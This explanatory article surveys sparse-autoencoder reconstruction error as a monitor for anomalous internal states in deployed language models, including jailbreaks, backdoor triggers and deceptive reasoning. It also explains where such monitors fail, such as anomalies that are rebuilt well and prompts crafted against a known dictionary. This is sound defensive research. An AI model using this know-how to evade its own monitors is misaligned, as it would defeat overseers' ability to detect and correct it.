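# Dictionary reconstruction error as a detector of anomalous internal states in deployed language models

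## What is a dictionary of a model's activations, and what is its reconstruction error?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train to break down a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers that make up the model's internal states. The autoencoder learns a large set of recurring patterns and rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few of them, which is why researchers also call it a dictionary. The rebuilt activation never exactly matches the original. The squared distance between the two is the reconstruction error, and an unusually large error might be a sign that a deployed model has entered a state unlike those of its ordinary work.

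Engineers used sparse autoencoders to find anomalies before modern language models existed. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) lists examples from 2014 and 2015. More recently, in *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) argue that a dictionary could flag an unfamiliar input to a language model before the model starts to answer. They expect such an input to produce a high reconstruction error, to activate an unusually large number of the dictionary's patterns, or both.

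### Activations

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention module, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to a running total, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write its content after layer $\ell$ as the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far:

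$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

Here $a_k$ is the contribution of the attention module in layer $k$, and $m_k$ is the contribution of the MLP. An activation is the vector at one layer for one token. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers each, so a prompt of 500 tokens produces 16,000 activations. A typical dictionary covers one layer, so a monitor built on it uses 500 of the 16,000.

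Individual activations are hard to interpret. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of a single neuron that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. The overlap does little harm as long as few concepts are present at once, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats rare concepts as the natural candidates for overlapping directions.

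How far this holds in real models is unsettled. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) developed the idea in small artificial networks and warned that the geometry found there might not carry over. Barez and colleagues still call superposition a hypothesis, since neurons can respond to several concepts for other reasons, and dictionaries can find readable patterns without it. An alarm based on reconstruction error can work either way, provided that a few learned directions rebuild ordinary activations fairly well and anomalous ones noticeably worse.

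### The sparse autoencoder

Let $x$ be an activation with $d$ numbers. The encoder computes a strength for each of $m$ features, where $m$ is much larger than $d$:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

The ReLU function replaces every negative value with zero, so a feature is either off or positive. Each feature also has a direction $d_i$, a vector as long as $x$ itself. The decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results, together with a constant vector:

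$$\hat{x} = b_{dec} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all these weights over a large collection of activations to make the following loss small on average:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by $\lambda$. Without the penalty, a network with so many features could copy its input without finding any structure in it. The penalty pushes training towards reconstructions that use few features. Training also usually holds the directions at length 1. Otherwise the network could reduce the penalty without changing its output, by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to compensate.

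In practice, dictionaries are large. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on a token on average. Roughly 65% of the features in the largest never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, so a dictionary's size can be a poor guide to how much of it is in use.

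Many researchers download a dictionary instead of training one. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released dictionaries for every layer of two of Google's Gemma 2 models. Gemma Scope 2 followed in 2025 and covers the whole Gemma 3 family, which ranges from 270 million to 27 billion parameters according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026). The data used to train a downloaded dictionary determine which activations count as ordinary. Lieberum and colleagues trained mainly on activations from the raw pre-trained models, whereas the Llama 3.1 8B dictionary that Suresh and colleagues used, with 65,536 features, was trained on chat conversations.

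### L1, TopK and JumpReLU

The penalty in the loss above is the L1 penalty, the sum of the feature strengths. Researchers want to keep the feature count, or L0, low, which is the number of features active on a token. But the count changes in jumps and so gives training no useful gradient, which is why they use L1 instead. L1 penalizes the strength of active features as well as their number. Suppose the right strength for a feature is 3 and $\lambda$ is 0.2. The loss $(3-f)^2 + 0.2f$ is smallest at $f = 2.9$, so the dictionary's value is slightly too low even when it has picked the right feature. Researchers call this shrinkage, and it adds to the error on ordinary text.

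In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) removed the penalty. Their TopK dictionary keeps the $k$ largest strengths on each token, sets the rest to zero and is trained on the squared error alone. They scaled it to 16 million features on OpenAI's GPT-4. According to Barez and colleagues, $k$ is usually between 32 and 150.

With this design, a monitor learns nothing from the number of active features, because that number is the same for every token. If $k$ is 64, a shopping list and a jailbreak both get 64 features per token. The monitor can then detect an unusual input only from the error or from which features fire. Suresh and colleagues restricted their experiments to L1 dictionaries for this reason.

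JumpReLU dictionaries let the number of active features vary between inputs. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) gave each feature its own learned threshold. Strengths below the threshold are set to zero and those above it are left unchanged, which avoids shrinkage. They penalise the number of active features directly and train the thresholds with an approximate gradient. The Gemma Scope dictionaries are this type.

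BatchTopK is a compromise that fixes the average number of active features over a batch of tokens but lets the number vary from token to token. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) reports counts from 1 to more than 80 per token, with the start-of-text marker at the low end. In deployment, a single fixed threshold replaces the comparison within the batch, so a prompt's count does not depend on what other users send at the same time.

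### Measuring the error

Suppose a dictionary has only two features, with directions (1,0,0) and (0,1,0), and ignore shrinkage. For the activation (3,0,0.1), the encoder gives the first feature a strength of 3 and the second a strength of 0, so the feature count is 1. The decoder returns (3,0,0). The difference between the activation and this reconstruction is (0,0,0.1), and its squared length, 0.01, is the reconstruction error. This activation is an ordinary one. The dictionary has no feature for the third direction, but ordinary activations have only a small component in that direction, so the error is small.

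*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studies the error vector $x - \hat{x}$, which contains more information than its size alone. For example, the error vectors (0,0,0.1) and (0.1,0,0) both have a squared length of 0.01, but the first comes from a direction missing from the dictionary and the second from a feature whose estimated strength was too low. A detector that uses only the size of the error can't distinguish the two.

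To judge a whole dictionary, researchers divide its average error by the average squared distance of the activations from their mean $\bar{x}$. The result is the fraction of variance unexplained:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

A fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means the reconstructions are no better than always predicting the mean activation. FVU can exceed 1, as *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) notes, when the reconstructions are less accurate than the mean. Templeton and colleagues report that their three dictionaries each explain at least 65% of the variance, which corresponds to an FVU of at most 0.35.

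A low FVU can be misleading. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, examined ten models in which a few enormous values put between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers along a single direction. Dictionaries reconstruct that direction almost perfectly, so the overall FVU is low even if they reconstruct the rest poorly. Their dictionary for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. If a share $w$ of the variance lies along a direction reconstructed without error, the FVU on everything else is $1/(1-w)$ times the overall FVU. This result concerns the average size of the error on ordinary text, but it matters for an alarm because an anomaly has to stand out against that unexplained third.

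FVU is an average over a dataset, but an alarm needs a number for each token, and that number depends on how the errors or activations are scaled. Suresh and colleagues divide each error by the median error on the dictionary's training data, so a typical error is 1. They then add a term for unusual features, so their final score combines the two. Gao and colleagues rescale every activation to length 1 before measuring the error. This makes errors easier to compare across tokens, but an activation that is strange only in its length would look normal. Templeton and colleagues multiply all activations by the same constant, which keeps differences in length.

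### The detection task

The monitor's operator starts with reference data, which consists of ordinary inputs that the operator trusts. The operator runs the model on them, records the activations at a chosen layer, and trains a dictionary or uses an existing one. The operator then measures how the anomaly score varies across other ordinary inputs and chooses a limit based on that spread, which is hard to do well. In deployment, the monitor computes the same score for each new input and raises an alarm if the score passes the limit.

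A dictionary gives an error for every token, but the operator usually wants one verdict per prompt, so the operator has to reduce these errors to a single score. Suresh and colleagues average over all tokens in their typo experiments and use the last token of the prompt in their jailbreak experiments. This choice can change the verdict. If one token in 500 has 50 times the usual error and the rest are normal, the average rises by only about 10%. Using the maximum error would catch that token, but it would also react to every harmless oddity in a long document.

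If an alarm set at a given limit flags 20 of 1,000 ordinary prompts and 40 of 50 anomalous ones, its false alarm rate is 2% and its detection rate is 80%. Lowering the limit can raise either rate but cannot reduce it.

AUROC summarises performance across all possible limits in one number, the chance that a random anomalous input scores above a random ordinary one. If ordinary inputs score 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 and anomalous inputs score 0.03 and 0.90, the anomalous input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Even when AUROC is high, the detection rate can be poor at a limit that keeps false alarms as rare as the operator needs.

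The usual alternative is a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and compares it with a cut-off. Its weights are learned from labelled examples, such as 500 activations from honest answers and 500 from lies. Barez and colleagues consider probes the more direct tool when the concept of interest is already known. Reconstruction error requires only ordinary data and no examples of the danger, so it is most useful for detecting dangers that nobody has thought to label.

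### Jailbreaks, backdoors and deception

An anomaly score measures how unfamiliar an internal state is, and whether it also detects dangerous states depends on the threat. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on AI systems partly by the stage of a system's life at which they happen. Jailbreaks happen during use and backdoors usually during training, while deceptive reasoning may involve no attacker at all.

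A jailbreak is a prompt written to get help that the model was trained to refuse. It works through wording alone, without changing the model's weights. Ideally, a monitor would flag the attempt by the end of the prompt, before the model starts to respond. Successful attempts matter most, so Suresh and colleagues compare successful jailbreaks with failed ones, which is a different test from comparing jailbreaks with harmless requests.

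A backdoor trigger is a word, phrase or other pattern that activates behaviour someone planted in the model during training. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor. A monitor would have to detect the change in activations that starts at the trigger, without knowing what the trigger is. The operator also has to assume that the reference data contains no triggered examples.

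Deceptive reasoning is computation in which a model works out how to give a user or overseer a false belief. The prompt may be ordinary, with anything unusual appearing only as the model reasons and writes its answer, so a monitor would have to score the tokens the model generates as well as those it reads. It would also have to avoid flagging harmless requests that involve deception, such as a request to summarize a fraud trial. Templeton and colleagues, who found features for lying and deception in Claude 3 Sonnet, caution that knowing about lies is different from lying.

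## Why would an unfamiliar internal state be rebuilt badly, and when would it not?

Factories have used alarms of this kind for decades. A chemical plant has many sensors whose readings rise and fall together. Engineers fit a statistical model to readings from a period of normal operation, then check whether each new set of readings agrees with it. The model is often principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions along which the readings vary most. PCA splits each new set of readings into a part that those directions explain and a remainder, and engineers monitor each with its own statistic.

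### T² and Q

Let $x$ be the readings of all the sensors at one moment, scaled so that each sensor has mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference data. The columns of the matrix $P$ are the $k$ principal directions, which have length 1 and stand at right angles to each other. The score $t_i$ is the measurement's position along direction $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the reference data along it. Yamanaka, Namba and colleagues (2024), in *A New Approach to Multivariate Statistical Process Control*, apply the method to a wastewater plant in Japan. In their account the two statistics are:

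$$T^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{t_i^2}{\lambda_i}, \qquad Q = \lVert x - PP^{\top}x \rVert^2$$

T² measures how extreme the measurement is within the explained part. Q is the squared length of the unexplained part, so it corresponds to a dictionary's reconstruction error.

Suppose two pressure gauges on the same pipe have a correlation of 0.9, and we keep only the component in which both rise together. On normal data, T² averages 1 and Q averages 0.1. If the pressure surges and both gauges read 4 standard deviations above their means, T² is 16.8 and Q is 0, because their readings are still equal. If a gauge breaks, so that one reads 1.5 standard deviations above its mean and the other 1.5 below, T² is 0 and Q is 4.5, which is 45 times its normal average. Separate alarms on the two gauges would probably miss the fault, since readings that far from the mean are not unusual.

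Tamura and Tsujita (2004) explain in *A Study on the Selection of Model Dimensions* that a high Q means the sensors have lost correlations they had in normal operation, whereas T² can rise with every correlation intact. They also found that the number of components affects which statistic responds to a fault. In a simulated chemical plant with 16 sensors, they added random noise to one pressure reading. Q was most sensitive to this fault with 13 components and T² with 14. They explain that the extra component points close to the direction of the fault, so it moves the fault out of the leftover and into the explained part. They recommend monitoring both statistics. Similarly, a larger dictionary might have a feature for something that a smaller one could only leave in its error.

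Yamanaka and colleagues merge Q and T² into one index, because plant operators found the distinction confusing. They divide each statistic by its alarm limit and take the average. The index is easier to read, but it can hide a fault. If Q is 1.8 times its limit and T² is 0.1 times its limit, the average is 0.95 and no alarm sounds.

Industrial monitoring has since moved beyond PCA. *Latent Variable Models in the Era of Industrial Big Data* (2022) describes systems that use an autoencoder's reconstruction error in place of Q, then locate the fault by finding the sensors that contribute most to the error. A language model's activation has no labelled sensors, so an engineer would learn much less from the last step. *Dynamic fault detection and diagnosis of industrial alkaline water electrolyzer process* (2024) describes monitoring hydrogen production equipment by the size of a sparse dictionary's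 reconstruction error, with the alarm limit set at the 95% level on normal data.

### Four unfamiliar states

The earlier small dictionary, with features (1,0,0) and (0,1,0), rebuilds the ordinary activation (3,0,0.1) with an error of 0.01. Its features cover only two of the three dimensions, so it behaves much like PCA with two components.

Suppose that half of the ordinary activations use only the first feature and half use only the second. The active feature has an average strength of 3, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the third number is always 0.1. A T²-like score can use feature strengths in place of PCA scores. This score is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a pair of strengths lies from the average pair, (1.5, 1.5), allowing for how the two strengths vary together. Ordinary activations score 2 on average, and one with a fairly high strength of 4 scores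 5.7.

| Internal state | Activation | Rebuilt version | Error | T²-like score | What flags it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary example | (3,0,0.1) | (3,0,0) | 0.01 | 1.0 | nothing |
| New direction | (2,0,2) | (2,0,0) | 4 | 4.4 | error |
| Two features that never occur together | (3,3,0.1) | (3,3,0) | 0.01 | 36 | T²-like score |
| The same, with one active feature allowed | (3,3,0.1) | (3,0,0) | 9.01 | 1.0 | error |
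| Extreme strength | (30,0,0.1) | (30,0,0) | 0.01 | about 3,000 | T²-like score |
| Harmful but ordinary in every respect | (3.2,0,0.1) | (3.2,0,0) | 0.01 | 1.3 | nothing |

The new direction produces 400 times the ordinary error. Its T²-like score is unremarkable because it reflects only the first feature, whose strength of 2 is within the normal range.

By contrast, the dictionary rebuilds (3,3,0.1) as well as it rebuilds an ordinary state, because both features are familiar and only their combination is strange. The state scores 36 only because the score takes into account that the features exclude each other. A simpler score that checked each strength separately would give (3,3,0.1) the same value as (3,0,0.1), since 3 and 0 are equally far from the average of 1.5. Combinations are easy to track with two features, but 65,536 features form about 2.1 billion pairs, and many harmless pairs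 will be missing from the reference data simply because both features are rare.

If the dictionary can use only one feature per token, as in a TopK dictionary with $k=1$, it has to drop one of the two features, and the error rises to 9.01. The T²-like score falls to 1.0 because the remaining feature looks normal on its own. A dictionary with an L1 penalty would keep both features, raising the feature count from 1 to 2. *Abnormal Event Detection and Location for Dense Crowds* (2018) treats both effects as signs of an abnormal event in surveillance video, which tends to need many dictionary elements and still leave a larger error.

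The extreme strength adds no error only because the toy encoder recovers strengths exactly. If it underestimated every strength by 3%, the error would be 0.82 for (30,0,0.1) and 0.018 for the ordinary example, so a real dictionary's error might give some warning. Dividing each error by the squared length of its activation would remove that warning, because the extreme state would then score lower than the ordinary one.

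Neither score can flag the last state without also flagging ordinary traffic. Such cases may be common. A model can behave very unusually while each of its activations looks normal, for example when it applies a familiar routine in a situation where that routine does harm.

### More features than dimensions

Dictionaries of realistic size no longer resemble PCA. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one with 16,896 features on GPT-2 activations of 768 numbers, which is 22 features per dimension. PCA can't have more components than dimensions, and when it has as many, Q is always 0. A dictionary's features can span the whole space many times over. Adding a third feature, (0,0,1), to the toy dictionary lets it rebuild (2,0,2) perfectly, so the error drops from 4 to 0. Once the features span the space,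 the dictionary no longer leaves out a fixed set of directions, so a state can't stand out just by pointing in one of them.

Without the sparsity limit, such a dictionary could learn to copy its input. *Do autoencoders need a bottleneck for anomaly detection?* (2022) reports that autoencoders without a narrow middle layer can still detect anomalies reasonably well, and concludes that copying is harder to learn than researchers had assumed. It does not prove that such networks never learn to copy.

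Limiting how many features can be active at once restores some of the error. If the dictionary has three features but can use only one at a time, it can keep just one of the 2s in (2,0,2), and the error is 4 again. PCA covers one flat region of the space, while a sparse dictionary covers a huge number of smaller regions, one for each permitted combination of features. Its error is at least the squared distance to the nearest of these regions, whose shape depends on the dictionary's design. According to the Kempner Institute's *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, each type of encoder projects onto its own constraint set, so two dictionaries trained on the same activations may differ in which states they rebuild badly.

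Choosing 64 features out of 65,536 gives about $10^{219}$ combinations, yet they cover little of a space with 4,096 dimensions. If the features and the activation all pointed in random directions, picking the 64 best features one after another would explain only about a quarter of the activation's squared length. The detector should therefore flag random noise. But a jailbroken model's activations may not be flagged, because they come from the same weights as ordinary ones and probably reuse many of the same directions.

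A dictionary's feature strengths also can't be negative. PCA rebuilds (-3,0,0.1) as accurately as (3,0,0.1), but the toy dictionary sets the negative strength to zero and leaves an error of 9.01, unless it has another feature pointing the opposite way.

The remaining source of error is the encoder, which can miss a good combination of features even when one exists. It computes one weighted sum per feature and applies a simple cut-off. O'Neill and colleagues prove that when there are more features than dimensions, such an encoder can't recover the right feature strengths for every sparse combination, even where a slower method could. They call this shortfall the amortisation gap.

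A dictionary can rebuild an activation badly even when one of its features points in exactly the right direction. For example, a dictionary might have three features in two dimensions, with directions (1,0), (0,1) and the diagonal (0.71,0.71). The encoder can be set to rebuild (3,0), (0,3) and (3,3) perfectly, using a single feature for each. The diagonal feature then needs a strongly negative bias to stay off for the first two activations and come on for (3,3). With these settings, the activation (1.5,1.5) switches on no feature, so its squared error is 4.5.

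Encoder mistakes like this could help detect anomalies, because training fits the encoder to the strengths and combinations found in ordinary data, so it is more likely to go wrong elsewhere. But they also raise the error on ordinary text, which makes anomalies harder to see. In the GPT-2 experiment, replacing the simple encoder with a larger one lowered the normalised average error from 0.061 to 0.055, while the average feature count fell from about 36 to 31. The monitor for hydrogen equipment solves for the best sparse strengths on every sample instead of using a learned encoder. This takes much more computation per activation.

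A standard dictionary can't register an anomaly that lies only in the order of activations, however good its encoder is, because it treats each activation separately. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) stress this independence in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, which studies image models. They prove that shuffling the activations within an input leaves the training objective unchanged, provided that their feature strengths move with them. The average error over a prompt is likewise the same in any order, so it will look normal if every activation is ordinary and only the sequence is strange.

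### Anomalies that an autoencoder rebuilds well

The assumption that anomalies are harder to rebuild than normal data can fail badly, as Bouman and Heskes show in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025). PCA rebuilds any point in the subspace spanned by its retained components with zero error, however far the point lies from the reference data. The paper also proves that linear autoencoders can fail in the same way.

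ReLU networks, which include most dictionaries, can behave similarly. Bouman and Heskes argue that beyond the edge of the training data, there may be no more units to switch on or off. The network is then linear in that area and may rebuild even distant points accurately. In small experiments with two-dimensional data, they found areas well outside the training data where the error was lower than for many normal points.

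They also tested a network that was trained on images of handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s and compressed each image to two numbers. They chose a pair of numbers away from those of the real digits, decoded it into an image and passed that image through the network. The image shared some features with the digits but looked like none of them. Its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the lowest error for a normal image was 8.47. In a network trained on 0s and 1s, a blend of the two digits had an error of 0.022, while the lowest error for a normal image was 1.61.

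Copying does not explain these results. Cai, Chen and Cheng prove in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective* (2024) that an autoencoder can't learn to copy its input when its middle layer has fewer than half as many units as the layers on either side. The networks trained on digits had only two units in their middle layer.

Bouman and Heskes searched for these anomalies, so an operator can't tell from their results how often one would turn up by itself. The problem appeared only in some runs, depending on the random seed and the choice of digits, and areas of low error sometimes disappeared after one round of training and came back after the next. An operator who has only ordinary data therefore can't easily tell whether a particular network is affected. Bouman and Heskes suggest deliberately searching for low-error anomalies before relying on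 a detector, with an optimisation method where the space is too large to search by eye.

Their dense autoencoders compressed the data into a few numbers instead of using a few features out of many, so the figures don't carry over to dictionaries of language model activations. Part of the mechanism does carry over, because a ReLU dictionary is also linear as long as the same features stay active. The toy state (30,0,0.1) therefore has a low reconstruction error for the same reason as a distant point in PCA. Someone who knows the dictionary could also work backwards by choosing a few feature strengths, decoding them and searching for a prompt that produces the resulting activation. Such a prompt may not exist, since text can't put a model into every conceivable state.

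### Does the dictionary need to have seen the anomaly?

Some alignment researchers have argued on a web forum that because a dictionary learns its features from data, it can have a feature for an anomaly only if the anomaly was in its training data. An operator who wants to catch unknown dangers can't ensure that the training data includes them.

A missing feature can itself reveal the anomaly, because the dictionary will rebuild the activation unusually badly. This happened to (2,0,2) before the toy dictionary gained its third feature. The method works for new directions, but the dictionary also lacks features for harmless novelties. *A Survey of Single-Scene Video Anomaly Detection* (2020) criticises sparse methods for relying heavily on memorised normal features, which makes it very important that the normal training data is exhaustive. Exhaustive data may be realistic for a camera fixed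 on one street, but a public chatbot receives rare languages, odd file formats and new slang every day.

The reply also uses only the size of the error, which raises a further doubt about why the autoencoder should be sparse at all. A dense autoencoder with a narrow middle layer also loses information, and it may be easier to train. The main practical reason to use a dictionary might then be that someone has already trained one for other research. The toy data lend this doubt some support, because PCA with a single component, which is a dense method, can also catch the strange combination. When fitted to the same ordinary activations, it leaves a Q of 4.5 for (3,3,0.1), which is 36 times the ordinary average.

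Sparsity should help when ordinary activations use every direction over time, but only a few at once. Suppose they lie along three axes, as $(a,0,0)$, $(0,a,0)$ or $(0,0,a)$, where $a$ varies. PCA with three components rebuilds every state exactly, including unfamiliar ones, and PCA with two rebuilds some ordinary states badly. A dictionary limited to one active feature rebuilds all the ordinary states exactly but gives the unfamiliar state $(2,2,2)$ a squared error of 8. The choice between sparse and dense therefore depends on how ordinary activations are distributed and which anomalies the operator wants to find.

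Under another proposal, which assumes the original objection is correct, the operator trains the dictionary on a mix of trusted data and untrusted data that may contain unidentified anomalies. If the untrusted data contains enough states like (2,0,2), the dictionary learns the feature (0,0,1) and the error no longer flags them. But the operator can now see that this feature fires on some untrusted inputs and never on trusted ones. The anomaly shows up in the features instead of the error, much as Tamura and Tsujita's sensor fault moved from Q to T². This does not help detect an anomaly that first appears after training, unless the operator retrains the dictionary.

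An operator whose dictionary was trained only on ordinary data could instead watch for changes in how features occur together, as the T²-like score does for (3,3,0.1). Correlations between features may be more informative than correlations between the raw numbers in an activation. A more ambitious version would trace circuits, the chains of features through which one layer influences the next, and look for familiar outputs that arise in unfamiliar ways. Either approach might fail against someone who designs an anomaly to avoid detection. Features may also be the wrong units to monitor, since a feature can help a researcher understand a model without its correlations changing when the model misbehaves.

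## What is the error made of on ordinary text?

A dictionary's error on ordinary text is large, and it varies from token to token in ways an operator can partly predict. An alarm that ignores this variation will often flag ordinary tokens of kinds the dictionary always reconstructs badly. The most detailed evidence comes from Engels and colleagues, who tried to predict the error from the activation.

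### Predicting the error

The researchers tested 329 ready-made dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B and two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They used 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection, and dropped roughly the first 200 tokens of each passage. This left about 247,000 activations. They fitted each regression on 150,000 of these and tested it on the other 97,000.

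One regression predicts the size of the error as a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 \approx a^{\top}x + b$$

The weights $a$ and the constant $b$ are the same for every token. On the held-out activations, this prediction explained between 70% and 95% of the variance in squared error, though it was weaker in the first and last few layers. Simpler predictors, including the identity of the token, the feature count, the length of the activation and the model's loss on the token, did much worse in most layers. The exception was the first few layers, where token identity predicted the error better than the activation did.

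Engels and colleagues suggest that much of the error consists of features the dictionary has not learned, each rarely active and nearly at right angles to the rest. This would explain why a weighted sum of the activation's numbers can predict the error's squared length. For example, if the third number is 2 on code tokens and 0 on all others, the toy dictionary with features (1,0,0) and (0,1,0) has a squared error of 4 on code and 0 elsewhere. A weight of 2 on the third number and 0 on the others predicts both values exactly.

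Another regression predicts the whole error vector, with a matrix $B$ in place of the weights:

$$x - \hat{x} \approx Bx + c$$

This regression worked less well, explaining between 15% and 72% of the variance when averaged over the dimensions of the activation. The abstract sums this up as "about half". The share fell as dictionaries grew larger or used more features per token. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that the average weights every dimension equally, however much it varies, so it is not the share of the total error that the regression explains.

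Shrinkage alone does not explain how well the regression predicts the error. The Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the original activations, and a regression could score well just by predicting the missing length. The predicted error would then point in the same direction as the activation, but the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.5, an angle of about 60 degrees.

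### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues call the part of the error vector that the regression predicts the linear error, and the remainder the nonlinear error. To explain the difference, they propose that the error has three sources:

$$x - \hat{x} = \text{missing features} + \text{dense part} + \text{introduced error}$$

Missing features are those too rare for a dictionary of that size to have learned. The dense part is spread over so many directions that no short list of features can rebuild it. Introduced error comes from the dictionary's mistakes, such as a wrong strength or a slightly wrong direction for a feature it has. The researchers think the linear error consists mostly of missing features and the dense part, while the nonlinear error is mostly introduced error.

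They tested the idea by training new dictionaries separately on the linear and nonlinear error from one Gemma 2 9B dictionary, chosen because the two kinds of error were about the same size. The dictionary trained on linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one trained on nonlinear error left 59%. Features from the linear error also scored about 5 percentage points higher on an automated interpretability test. Both gaps are in the expected direction but small.

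A test on artificial activations gave stronger support. Engels and colleagues built activations from a dictionary's features and added known amounts of noise to imitate the dense part and the introduced error. Their estimates correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 and 0.90. The method failed when they used sums of random vectors instead of learned features, so it depends on real activations having a structure like the dictionary's.

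In the middle layers, the linear error shrinks as dictionaries grow, while the nonlinear error stays roughly constant if the feature count is held fixed. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* quotes their fitted curve for a dictionary with $m$ features:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = 0.186 + 2.708\,m^{-0.317}$$

On this curve, a dictionary with 16,384 features leaves 31% of the variance unexplained and one with about a million leaves 22%, so making the dictionary 64 times as large lowers the baseline error by only about 30%. The floor of 18.6% is an extrapolation, and a different kind of dictionary might get below it.

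A better encoder helps even less. When Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with a slower search for good feature strengths, the total error fell by 3% to 5% and the nonlinear error barely changed. The amortisation gap that O'Neill and colleagues described therefore seems to be a minor part of the error in these dictionaries. The result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the dictionary itself introduces most of the nonlinear error, unless the problem is mainly in the learned directions, which a better encoder can't fix.

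### Is the error worse than random noise?

Researchers often check a dictionary by putting the rebuilt activation back into the model and measuring how far the next-token probabilities shift. In a 2024 experiment on GPT-2's residual stream, the dictionary's error shifted them 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as random noise of the same size. This was worrying because it looked as if dictionaries were losing exactly the information that the model relied on.

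Random noise turned out to be a poor comparison because it is equally likely to point in any direction, whereas real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Lee and Heimersheim repeated the experiment with a different baseline in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024). They took the difference between two unrelated activations, scaled it to the size of the dictionary's error and added it to the original activation. They did this with pairs of real activations and with pairs of random activations that had the same mean and covariance as real ones.

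Compared with either baseline, the dictionary's error no longer looked unusually harmful. At layer 6, the effects were nearly the same. Engels and colleagues write that the effect "disappears". This slightly overstates the result, because Lee and Heimersheim found considerable variation between layers and did not explain it. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) later made the same kind of comparison, testing disturbances along learned features against several baselines, including differences between random activations.

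So on ordinary text, the error vector affects the model much as a step towards some other ordinary activation would. Engels and colleagues also found that the linear and nonlinear parts of the error raise the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size. These results are averages over many tokens, and a small error could still contain something important for safety.

### Which ordinary tokens have large errors?

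Larger dictionaries mostly have high error on the same tokens as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues took pairs of dictionaries for one layer of Gemma 2 9B and predicted the larger one's squared error by multiplying the smaller one's by a constant. The predictions were good for every pair, but they were worse when the dictionaries differed more in size. An operator who finds that a certain kind of token keeps triggering the detector can't expect a larger dictionary to fix this.

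The error also depends on a token's position in the text. Lieberum and colleagues found that it starts close to zero and rises quickly over the first few tokens. In the residual stream, it keeps rising, then gradually levels off. Gao and colleagues also found later tokens harder to reconstruct and suggest that activations contain more features as the context grows. This is why Engels and colleagues left out the early tokens. But many chat messages are shorter than 200 tokens, so their figures provide little information about the error on much of the text a chatbot's monitor would check.

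Position could also make a detector look better than it is. If the jailbreaks in an experiment are long and the harmless requests are short, the jailbreaks will tend to have a higher average error even if their internal states are normal.

A few tokens have activations many times longer than the rest. Delisle and Tan measured the error on these separately, leaving out the single dominant direction. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the average squared error was about 21,000 on the very long activations and 1,170 on the others. The long ones made up less than 2% of tokens but contributed about a quarter of the error. An alarm on raw error that flagged 2% of Qwen's tokens might flag little besides these long activations. In GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, the long activations had less than half the usual error, so an operator can't apply one model's correction to another.

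Part of the error in Qwen comes from the sparsity limit. On its very long activations, the dictionary uses about 63 of its 64 allowed features for the dominant direction and those close to it. When Delisle and Tan removed that direction before training, the average error on these tokens fell from 21,000 to about 2,500, which is still two and a half times the new average for other tokens.

The kind of text changes the direction of the error as well as its size. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) examines the directions along which a dictionary's error vectors vary most. The standard deviation along the direction of greatest variation is about 3 on English web text and 4 to 9 on German and French Wikipedia. On code, the main direction runs from indentation spaces to fragments of variable names.

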